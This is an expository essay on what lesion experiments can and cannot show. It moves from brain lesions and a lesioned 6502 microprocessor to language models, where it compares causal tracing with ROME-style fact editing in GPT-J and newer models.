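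Fakhar and Hilgetag's Shapley values ranked one neuron as the most important in the network, although removing it alone had no effect. A Shapley value averages a neuron's effect over many combinations of lesions, so the ranking partly reflects how the neuron affects networks that have already lost other parts. It does not measure how much the intact network relies on that neuron or show what the neuron computes.

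Testing every combination also soon becomes impractical. Nineteen neurons can be present or absent in 524,288 combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orderings of the neurons. Nobody can do this with a living brain, but researchers can estimate the values from patients whose strokes damaged different sets of areas. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* does so for movement problems, with the brain divided into 150 areas.

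Backups complicate conclusions drawn from spared abilities as well as lost ones. If a patient can still do something after losing an area, the area may have had no role in it, or another area may have taken over. The same problem arises when an experimenter removes a microprocessor's transistors one at a time, and in some language models, which compensate for ablated components.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

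Neuropsychologists try to avoid some of these problems by comparing patients. A patient who performs much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, illustrate its weakness with an injured knee. Someone with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run, because running puts more strain on the knee. This does not mean that walking and running depend on separate parts of the body.

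A second patient with the opposite pattern makes this explanation less likely. The two patients form a double dissociation, traditionally taken to show that each has damage to a different module, or specialised component. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a well-known example of two patients with reading problems. KT could read all regular words and invented words, but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Some researchers concluded that the brain has one module for known words and another for spelling rules.

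Two other patients, CAV and PW, showed opposite patterns when reading concrete and abstract words. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, whereas PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. A difference in severity could not easily explain this, because if both kinds of word depended on one system, the patient with more damage to it should have been worse at both.

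In 1995 David Plaut produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a simulated network that had no module for either kind. The network had learned to map 40 written words to their meanings, and then to their pronunciations. Units that represented letters sent signals through intermediate units to 98 units that represented features of meaning. These meaning units exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, which helped turn a rough pattern of features into the correct meaning.

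In Plaut's network, concrete words had more features than abstract ones, so the clean-up units had more information to use. Abstract words relied less on these units and more on the signals from the letters. Removing connections from the letter units to the intermediate units mainly impaired the network's performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its performance on concrete words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, standard neuropsychological reasoning would have taken this as evidence of separate modules for the two kinds of word. But both kinds used both sets of connections.

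Bullinaria reasonably objects that this is partly a dispute about the word "module", since the two sets of connections did contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. The double dissociation did show that the two lesions had damaged different things. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that one was a store of abstract words and the other a store of concrete words.

Malharin and colleagues tested whether damage to a single set of connections could also produce both patterns. They used a simpler network, with no intermediate or clean-up units, and taught it 60 concrete words, such as "tent", and 20 abstract ones, such as "rent". They trained ten versions and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in each copy.

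Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients were worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always affected concrete words more. Random damage to the first set of connections alone therefore produced a double dissociation.

Their standard was lenient, however, because they counted any network that made larger errors on one kind of word than on the other. With 100 random lesions, some networks could show the less common pattern by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes the apparent double dissociations in another network as the two tails of a bell curve. Chance should matter less in a large system, where each neuron has only a small effect. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations in small networks disappeared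 when they made the networks larger.

The differences in real patients can be much bigger, such as the 54-percentage-point gap between PW's scores for concrete and abstract words. But the best-known patients are those with the clearest dissociations, as Bullinaria points out, so they are not a representative sample.

Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering how the mind is organised. Researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. Even a single dissociation can be informative if a theory cannot explain it. For example, some network models of reading have difficulty explaining patients who can read real words but not invented ones.

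### Strokes follow blood vessels

Researchers who want to locate a function from human lesions usually combine brain scans from many patients. They divide the brain into small cubes called voxels and test, for each voxel, whether patients with damage there are more likely to have the deficit. This would work well if damage to one voxel were independent of damage to the others. But a blocked artery cuts off blood to a whole territory, so some areas tend to be damaged together.

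Suppose damage anywhere in area A causes a deficit, and area B, which lies closer to the artery, has no role. Of 100 patients, 30 have damage to B and the front half of A, 30 have damage to B and the back half of A, and 40 have damage to neither area. The 60 patients with damage to A have the deficit. Each half of A is damaged in only 30 of them, whereas B is damaged in all 60, so a voxel-by-voxel test would link the deficit most strongly to B. Adding more patients with the same patterns of damage would make this wrong result look more certain.

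Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error could be. They used scans from 581 people with strokes, but invented the deficits so they would know the correct answer. They chose a voxel, pretended that a function depended only on it, and labelled every patient with damage there as having lost the function. Then they ran the standard test and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the area the test identified. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels.

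The average error in locating a function was 15.7 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 9.15, which is enough to place the function in the wrong lobe of the brain. The errors tended to follow the arteries, and often shifted the apparent location towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches.

A function that depends on a single voxel is unrealistic, so the researchers also used Brodmann areas, the numbered regions of a standard map of the cortex. They assigned a deficit to 90% of the patients who had damage to at least a fifth of the chosen area. The average error was 15.9 millimetres. Using the voxel with the strongest statistical result instead of the centre of the identified area reduced the error only to 15.2 millimetres.

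Mah and colleagues then simulated visuospatial neglect, a disorder in which patients ignore one side of space. Researchers had disagreed about whether it results from damage to Brodmann areas 39 and 44 or to the superior temporal gyrus, a fold of the temporal lobe. In the simulation, damage to either Brodmann area could cause the deficit, but the standard test placed it mostly in the superior temporal gyrus. The evidence for the superior temporal gyrus could therefore have arisen even if the two Brodmann areas were responsible for neglect, though the simulation does not prove that they are.

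Because the deficits were invented, the study cannot show how wrong any particular published map is. Two errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out, so Mah and colleagues go too far in arguing that real deficits could only increase the error. Still, there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel, and repeating a study with more stroke patients would not remove the bias.

A better method is to analyse all the damaged areas together. Mah and colleagues did this with a machine-learning program and correctly identified areas 39 and 44. In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) stresses that such methods are needed even when a function depends on a single area, because the main problem is the pattern of the lesions.

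In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024), Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues tested four methods on the same 581 scans, which they divided into 41 Brodmann areas. When one area was responsible for an all-or-nothing deficit, the two methods that tested each area separately always found it, but they also wrongly implicated more than half of the areas that had no role. The two methods that considered all the areas together, one of them based on Shapley values, made no mistakes.

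The better methods were less accurate when two areas could partly replace each other and performance declined gradually with damage. They classified only 52% and 64% of areas correctly, compared with 19% and 33% for the simpler methods. Zavaglia and colleagues cite two less favourable comparisons. One found no clear advantage in considering all the areas together, and in the other, a method that did so still shifted the results along the blood vessels.

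No analysis of lesion data can show whether a region matters if too few patients have damage there. *Lesion locations are associated with cognitive impairment after ischemic stroke* analysed scans from 522 patients, but left out the territories of the anterior and posterior cerebral arteries because too few patients had damage in them. The regions missing from such a map may be just as important as those it covers.

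### Where lesion evidence is sound

Despite these problems, Mah and colleagues regard lesions as essential for finding which parts of the human brain a function depends on. Magnetic or electrical stimulation from outside the head can also disrupt an area, but only briefly and only in the parts of the cortex it can reach.

Lesions can also show that a part is not needed. After their motor cortex was lesioned, Kawai's rats performed their old movements without practising again, so the remaining circuits must have contained enough information to produce them. The motor cortex may have held a second copy, but the experiment rules out that it held the only one.

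A lost ability is better evidence when the loss persists, related abilities survive, and the experimenter chose the location of the lesion. *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) met these conditions in rats that pressed three levers in a set order. Six rats practised one sequence until it became automatic. After the researchers destroyed the rats' motor cortex, five of the six returned to their previous level within a few days. The sixth had learned to reach the levers in an unusually contorted posture, which may have required more dexterity.

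Seven other rats learned to follow lights that showed which lever to press next, and then to repeat the sequence from memory. After the same lesion, they did no better than chance, and another month of training did not restore their earlier success rate. A brief disturbance of other circuits cannot explain a loss that lasted this long. The rats could still press individual levers, so they had not simply lost control of their paws. Most of their errors were turns to the wrong lever. This is strong evidence that rats need their motor cortex to put movements together in a changing order, although it does not show that the cortex stores the movements.

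When Mizes and colleagues trained rats on both an automatic sequence of lever presses and a task in which the order changed, even the automatic sequence came to depend on the motor cortex. A simulation suggested that circuits below the cortex can take over a sequence if each movement reliably predicts the next, but that the second task makes this prediction unreliable because different movements can follow the same lever press. Whether a rat needed its motor cortex for a familiar sequence therefore depended on what else it had practised.

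## Lesioning a microprocessor whose design is known

When a neurologist infers an area's function from a lesion, nobody can check the inference against a known answer. Mah and colleagues got around this by inventing the deficits. Another approach is to lesion a machine whose engineers know what every part does. If the method gives a wrong answer about the machine, we can see the mistake and how it arose.

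The radio was the first machine used this way, although only in thought experiments. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, the psychologist Gregory points out that a radio may howl when someone removes a part, but that doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. A radio can howl when some of its amplified signal leaks back to the input and is amplified again. Removing a resistor that limits the amplification could turn a harmless leak into a howl, although the resistor's job was only to set the amplification. Gregory had made this argument in the late 1950s against neurologists who assumed that a symptom after brain damage was something the lost area had been suppressing. In his view, removing a part leaves a different machine, in which all the remaining parts work under new conditions. The neurologists' reading is sometimes correct, as it was for the self-inhibiting neuron in Fakhar and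 Hilgetag's game-playing network, but you can't tell from the symptom alone.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Lazebnik (2002) satirised his own field by imagining biologists who know only that a radio plays music and who remove its parts one at a time. One laboratory finds that the music stops without a certain wire, follows the wire to a long extendable rod, and names the rod the Most Important Component. Another finds that its radios need a graphite object and can do without the rod. The dispute lasts until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio needs. The parts are evidently aerials for different wavebands. Each laboratory was right about its own radios, but only for one position of the switch.

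Lazebnik also argued that even a complete list of parts, connections and lesion effects would often not be enough to repair a radio. The list would help if a component had burnt out, but not if several adjustable components were badly tuned, because their settings do not show in their appearance or connections. Facts in a language model are more like settings than components, since training changes the weights but not the network's layout.

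A reply, *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues that people who edit genomes can work like software engineers and alter an organism without understanding it deeply. This is a fair defence of editing as a practical tool, but it also means that a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor knows how the system works.

### Breaking 3,510 transistors one at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Each of its transistors is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two.

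A team called Visual6502 had already recovered the circuit by dissolving the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographing the silicon under microscopes, and working out how 3,510 transistors were connected. Software based on this circuit can calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording could therefore damage any transistor and then start again with an intact chip, which nobody can do with an animal.

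Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Nobody played them, because the simulation was too slow and did not include the joystick hardware. For each damaged transistor, they checked whether the console still got far enough to draw the first picture of each game.

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high so that the switch stayed on, though they describe this as removing the transistor.

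| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

The counts in the first two rows leave 3,510 − 1,565 − 1,560 = 385 transistors that mattered for some games but not others. The last two rows add up to 386, so one of the published counts is probably off by one, but this doesn't affect the argument. The lesion counts exclude the chip's 1,018 transistors of another type, which the Visual6502 team had inferred from the rest of the circuit.

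An experimenter who knew nothing about processors might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". In a 2016 draft, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude that such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game, but the chip's design shows that this conclusion is false. They changed the phrase to "uniquely necessary" in the published version, which is correct if it refers only to these three games and this kind of damage.

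### What a "Donkey Kong transistor" does

The processor reads an instruction from memory, carries it out, and moves on to the next. One common instruction is to add two numbers. The chip stores numbers in binary, as strings of ones and zeros, and adds them with a row of one-bit adders, one for each binary place. Each adder receives a digit from each number, A and B, and a carry C from the place to its right. It produces a digit of the sum and a carry for the place to its left:

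sum = A XOR B XOR C

carry out = (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B))

AND gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one is, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. A few transistors can perform each of these operations.

Suppose we keep a transistor switched on so that it holds the output of "A AND B" at 0 in the adder for the fours place, the third from the right in binary. The adder now loses the carry whenever both numbers have a 1 in that place. The processor still adds 5 and 2 correctly, because they are 101 and 010 in binary, and only 5 has a 1 in the fours place. But 5 and 6 are 101 and 110, so the processor loses the carry into the eights place and gives 3 instead of 11.

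The damaged transistor will stop a game from starting if the game's opening instructions add two numbers that both contain a four and depend on the answer, but a game that adds no such numbers in its opening instructions will start normally. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games to fail, the transistor would look specific to Donkey Kong, even though it helps carry a digit in any program that adds. Jonas and Kording call the game-by-game result "grossly misleading" and do not expect it to generalise to other games. Testing a fourth game could remove some transistors from the group of 186, if damaging them also stopped that game, and add others that had seemed harmless.

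The type of damage matters too. If we forced the same transistor off instead of on, the output of "A AND B" would stay at 1, and the adder would pass on a carry even when there was none. It would then compute 5 + 2 as 15, and a different set of programs would fail.

Donkey Kong's instructions are stored on a cartridge outside the processor. The processor only reads and carries them out, so none of these transistors stores any part of the game. An experimenter who concluded that the 186 transistors store the games would be wrong about every one, even though damaging any of them reliably stopped a game.

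### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording also applied several methods that neuroscientists use to analyse recordings and wiring. Grouping transistors by their connections produced several "types", although all 3,510 are physically the same type. A few transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as neurons in visual areas might, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over small regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers in use) affect the accumulator, where results collect, but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's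 clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The methods found real features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already knew the design.

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some listeners said they had thought of the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have many circuits that can take over for one another, they respond differently to the same situation at different times, and evolution has made them highly specialised. They also change their connections as they learn, whereas a processor runs any program on the same hardware.

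Backup circuits and changing connections only make lesions harder to interpret in a brain. Jonas and Kording similarly reply that the chip has one type of transistor, behaves identically every time and allows any experiment, so there is little reason to expect a method that fails on it to work on something more complicated.

The objection about specialisation is stronger. A processor is meant to be general-purpose, so no transistor could be specific to a game, and any search for one was bound to mislead. Many brain areas are more specialised, such as area MT, which is specialised for motion. Neuroscientists also usually damage whole areas rather than single cells. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying the console's entire graphics chip might roughly separate one function from another. They deny that this would amount to understanding, but it would give a correct answer to an experimenter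 who only wanted to know which chip draws the picture.

The separation of program and hardware also limits what the study can show about storage. The games are kept outside the processor, so it is always wrong to infer from a lesion in the processor that a game is stored there. In a brain, learning changes the circuits that do the processing, and in a language model the same weights process text and hold what the model has learned. The inference could be correct in either, but results from the chip can't show how often.

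Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, objects to the test itself because a game either starts or crashes, while damage to a brain more often changes behaviour by degrees. Benster cites an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. The fish swim to hold their position when a moving pattern below them imitates a current. Some lesions made them swim less vigorously, as expected, but destroying part of an area thought to be important for swimming made them swim more often.

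Starting up is also only a small part of a game. If the console needs a transistor only later, for example to register that a barrel has hit the player, disabling it would count as harmless in this test. Some of the 1,565 transistors that appeared to have no effect may therefore be essential for playing.

Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Suppose the chip with the faulty adder only added pairs of numbers, and we compared its answers with the correct ones. Every wrong answer would be too small by exactly eight, and the errors would occur only when both numbers had a 1 in the third binary place, which stands for four. Anyone who knew binary arithmetic could deduce that the damage had blocked a carry from that place. This is the same lesion that made a transistor look specific to Donkey Kong,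 but here we control the input and can see what kind of mistake the chip makes.

Jonas and Kording could in principle have written such a program, but chose the games because experimenters cannot yet make an animal's brain perform one operation at a time. Benster instead suggests stimulating a few components while watching their output. Setting the inputs of one transistor would quickly reveal how it works. The experimenter could then do the same for a logic operation, an adder, and eventually the whole chip. This requires knowing where each module begins and ends. Nobody knows this for a brain, or even whether a brain has such a hierarchy of modules.

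Their study is strong evidence against naming a part after the behaviour that fails without it, but much weaker evidence against lesions in general, because the task was so poorly suited to lesioning.

### The cost of testing every combination

Breaking transistors one at a time cannot reveal two that back each other up, because when one is broken the other still does the job. Testing every pair would take 3,510 × 3,509 / 2 = 6,158,295 tests for each game. At one second per test, a single computer would need about 71 days. To look only for backups, we could restrict the search to the 1,565 transistors that were harmless to break on their own, which form 1,223,830 pairs. But we would then miss any case in which a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first.

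Testing every pair of transistors is therefore feasible in a simulated chip, though not in a brain. Larger combinations quickly become impractical even in simulation. There are about 7.2 billion sets of three transistors, and testing them all at the same speed would take 228 years for one game. If any number of transistors can be broken at once, there are 2³⁵¹⁰ combinations, a number with 1,057 digits.

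Without assumptions about the circuit, we can't infer the results for some combinations of lesions from the results for others, so we have to test them all. A chip might work under every combination except one, and only testing that combination would reveal it. Even with all the results available, summarising them can be difficult. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the exact calculation of Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all combinations, as NP-complete for large systems. This means that no known method stays practical in every case as the system grows, though a system with a simple, regular structure may still be easy to analyse.

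In practice, researchers test only a sample of the possible combinations of lesions, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did. Their network had 51 connections, which could be present or absent in about 2.3 quadrillion combinations, and they tested around 70,000 combinations of lesions in all.

A Shapley value also leaves out timing. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares it to giving each member of an orchestra one rating for the whole piece, which doesn't show when each player mattered.

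### Lesions in trained networks

Researchers know every connection in a trained artificial network, but they did not decide what each neuron should do. This makes the network a closer match to a brain than a processor is, but it also means there is no designer's plan to check conclusions against.

Researchers at DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks to see whether those with easily interpreted responses mattered most. Highly selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones. Like the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness, a neuron can respond selectively without being especially important to performance. Networks that had merely memorised their training data depended much more on individual neurons than networks that performed well on new examples. The effect of a lesion therefore depends partly on how the network solved its task.

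Fakhar and Hilgetag did not design their game-playing network either, but evolved it by repeatedly altering networks at random and keeping those with the best scores. When they removed neurons one at a time, most removals made little difference, but removing either of two neurons improved the score, which suggested that those two were harming performance. When they removed neurons in many different combinations, a different neuron had a clearly harmful effect.

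Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how each single lesion changed the correlations between the activity of different neurons. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes in correlation had no relationship to the Shapley values. They warn that the agreement between the changes in correlation and in score could create false confidence in the results of single lesions. Both measures came from the same lesions, so neither could reveal a neuron that matters only when others are missing. Causal tracing and weight editing differ more from each other than these two measures do, but their agreement on the middle layers could likewise reflect something other than storage.

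Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that researchers should use single lesions less for mapping functions and more for testing specific hypotheses. They cite an experiment by Inagaki and colleagues on mice that had to remember during a delay which response to make. Neurons in part of the motor cortex stayed active throughout. The experiment tested the hypothesis that this activity settles into one of a few stable states, each leading to a different choice. As the hypothesis predicts, the activity usually returned to the same state after a brief disturbance, and when it ended up in a different state, the mice chose wrongly.

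## Editing a fact in a layer where tracing does not place it

Causal tracing and ROME both worked best in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, and Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that those layers store facts. This inference is not safe, because an edit can also succeed in a layer that did not store the old fact. A two-layer model small enough to work out by hand shows how this can happen.

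### A fact in layer 1 and an edit in layer 2

Let e1, e2 and e3 be vectors of length one at right angles. The residual stream has a single position and starts as e1, which stands for the Eiffel Tower. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model outputs "Paris" if the stream contains more of e2 than of e3, and "Rome" if it contains more of e3.

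Layer 1 holds the fact. Its matrix, W1 = e2e1ᵀ, maps e1 to e2. Layer 2 adds nothing to the stream, because W2 = 0. The final stream is therefore e1 + e2, and the model outputs "Paris".

Now add (e3 − e2)e1ᵀ to W2 and leave W1 alone. Layer 2 receives e1 + e2 and responds to the e1 in it by adding e3 − e2:

(e1 + e2) + (e3 − e2) = e1 + e3

The model answers "Rome" although W1 is unchanged, so this edit is an override. If we add the same matrix to W1 instead, W1 becomes e3e1ᵀ and the fact itself changes. The final stream is again e1 + e3, so we cannot tell from the output which edit we made.

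Zeroing a layer's output can, as the table shows.

| Layer zeroed | Before any edit | After editing layer 1 | After editing layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| Layer 1 | No city | No city | Rome |
| Layer 2 | Paris | Rome | Paris |

Before any edit, zeroing correctly identifies layer 1 as the source of the answer. After the edit to layer 2, zeroing layer 2 brings "Paris" back, because layer 1 still supplies it. We can also tell the edits apart by reading the stream between the layers, which is e1 + e2 ("Paris") if we edited layer 2 and e1 + e3 ("Rome") if we edited layer 1.

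Causal tracing would also correctly place the original fact in layer 1. Suppose the noise removes e1, so that neither layer adds anything. Restoring layer 1's clean output, e2, brings back "Paris", while restoring layer 2's clean output, which is zero, has no effect. Yet the edit works equally well in layer 2, where the tracing effect is zero.

### What a layer needs for an edit to work

The same reasoning applies to a real MLP layer. Let k be the key that enters the MLP's second matrix W at "Tower", and let d be any change we would like to make to the stream there. Choose a vector u for which uᵀk = 1, and replace W with W + duᵀ. The layer's output at "Tower" becomes

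(W + duᵀ)k = Wk + d

so the edit adds exactly d to the stream.

To leave other keys undisturbed, u must also give zero when multiplied by each of them. Such a u exists exactly when k is not a linear combination of those keys. An edit that changes this answer and leaves the protected keys alone is therefore possible at a layer if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The layer's key for the subject is not zero, and is not a linear combination of the keys to be protected.
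- Some vector d, added to the stream at that point, makes the later layers produce the new answer.

Neither condition depends on whether W stored the old fact. Most layers in a large model could plausibly meet both, because the subject's key is usually distinctive and later layers can respond to many changes in the stream. The last layer is an exception because no attention follows it, so a change at "Tower" cannot reach "in", where the model produces its answer.

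### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

The two-layer model proves only that an edit and a fact can be in different places. Hase and colleagues tested whether this happens in the 28-layer model GPT-J. They took a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, because a fact must be stored in the model before it can be located. For each fact, they compared the effect of tracing at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. Meng and colleagues had compared only averages over many facts.

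They measured an edit by its rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. They also expressed the tracing effect as a fraction, so that 0 means that restoring clean activity did nothing and 1 means that it brought back the whole of the probability lost to the noise. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and used the largest effect at any token.

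By this measure, many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing GPT-J. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. ROME still changed the answers. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the 28th and last. We would expect this exception if a change made at the subject's last token in the final layer cannot reach later tokens.

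At layer 6, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful on facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. If edits worked best where tracing placed the fact, it should have been positive.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

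These percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96% in every layer except the last, so most of the variation must lie between that layer and the others, and knowing the layer is enough to predict it. That left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also measured how well ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases, which is a fairer test because the edits vary more in quality. There, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. That is more than the earlier 0.1, but still very little for a method meant to show where to edit.

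The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second question dataset, zsRE, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them. If most facts are spread over many layers, an edit almost anywhere will hit part of the fact, which could explain the result. They therefore looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, tracing raised the explained variation from 92.7% to 92.9%.

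### Four other editing tasks

Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" differs from causal tracing in several ways. Tracing starts from a noisy input and tries to recover the true answer, whereas the editor starts from a normal input and wants a false one. Hase and colleagues devised four tasks to find out whether these differences explained the mismatch. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original task was to make GPT-J answer "Sweden". The new ones were:

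- **Reversal:** make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy.
- **Erasure:** make "Spain" as unlikely as possible.
- **Amplification:** make "Spain" even more likely.
- **Forcing:** add noise to the subject, as in tracing, and make the model answer "Spain" anyway.

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT (a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers), and with fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table shows how much tracing added, in percentage points, to the share of variation in rewrite score explained by the choice of layer alone.

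| | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The erasure results are the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help someone remove it. The two-layer model offers a possible reason why it did not. If we add −e2e1ᵀ to W2, layer 2 cancels whatever layer 1 supplies, and the final stream is e1, which contains no city. The rewrite score measures only the output, so this edit scores as a perfect erasure even though W1 still holds the fact.

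Forcing is the editing task most similar to tracing, since it uses the same noisy input and has the same goal. It also produced the strongest relationship between tracing results and editing success, but only with fine-tuning, and the improvement was only about 3 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other tasks. They suspect deeper reasons for the remaining mismatch.

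An edit can work in a layer where tracing does not place the fact, partly because an editor has more vectors to choose from. Tracing tests only whether the vectors the model computed in the clean run can restore the answer when put back at a given place. An editor can use any vector that works, including one the model would never compute by itself. A layer whose own output contributes almost nothing to "Spain" can therefore still be a good place for an edit that produces that answer.

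### "Many layers could store a fact"

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that the model has gathered over five or ten others, whether the edited layer comes before or after them. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly proposed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. But on Hase and colleagues' hypothesis, a layer can take a new fact whether or not it held the old one, so a successful edit to a layer is not evidence that the old fact was stored there.

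Hase and colleagues found their own hypothesis puzzling because swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages its performance. Each layer depends on receiving the right kind of input from the ones before it. But ROME searches for a vector that works at the layer being edited, with the later layers unchanged, rather than moving weights from one layer to another. The damage from swapping layers therefore does not count against the hypothesis.

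They also concede that tracing and editing may reveal different things. Tracing shows where the model's activity carries information about the fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. If so, the tracing results could be sound but useless for choosing a layer to edit, and a successful edit would not add support to a claim about where the fact is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined this second issue using edits at random places.

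This concession weakens their conclusion that the assumption that one should edit the weights where knowledge is stored "turns out to be false". Their experiments show that edits need not be made where tracing finds the strongest effect. That means edits need not be made where the fact is stored only if tracing finds the storage location, which the concession puts in doubt. The override hypothesis does not depend on tracing finding the storage location in every case, though. ROME succeeded for the same facts at layers from one end of GPT-J to the other, and it is hard to believe that each of these layers held every fact.

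### Results from newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021, and Hase and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to larger models. Later work has mostly confirmed that tracing is a poor way to choose a layer, but suggests that it does better than chance.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B to test whether each fact has its own best layer. For the CounterFact facts, choosing the best layer for each fact gave 100% success in all three models, but using one layer for every fact gave at least 98.7%. The individual fact hardly mattered to the choice of layer, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' findings. Datta and colleagues conclude that good layers are a property of the model and largely independent of the data. That conclusion is too strong for Gemma, where the layer with the best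 combined score ranged from 11 to 41 across five datasets.

The layer picked by tracing was often not the best one. On a dataset of biographies, it gave a success rate of 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma, compared with 82.6% and 85.4% for the best fixed layer. But tracing beat random choice on the zsRE questions. Its combined scores in the three models were 0.69, 0.85 and 0.75, compared with averages of 0.63, 0.83 and 0.71 for three randomly chosen layers. Datta and colleagues' own gradient-based method scored slightly higher than tracing in all three models.

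*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares tracing and editing results in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and each position can use information from every other position, including later ones. The main tracing effect was again in the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, but the layers where they worked best overlapped only partly with those identified by tracing. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing them.

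A third comparison is more favourable to tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a version of Gemma3 that handles images and text, editing layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. But three of the four gains were smaller than half a point, and the last layers are a weak baseline because little of the model comes after them for an edit to influence.

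These favourable results are averages over many facts, so they are consistent with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. On average, tracing points to the early and middle layers, and edits tend to work well there. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose the layer for editing that fact, and none of these three experiments repeats that test. Averages may be enough for most editing. *Moir* (2026), a recent editing method, still uses tracing to choose a block of layers for each model.

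### Is tracing the faulty measure?

When two measures disagree, either of them may be wrong. A defender of localisation can accept everything Hase and colleagues found and still argue that facts have a location, that editing there has advantages, and that tracing fails to find that location.

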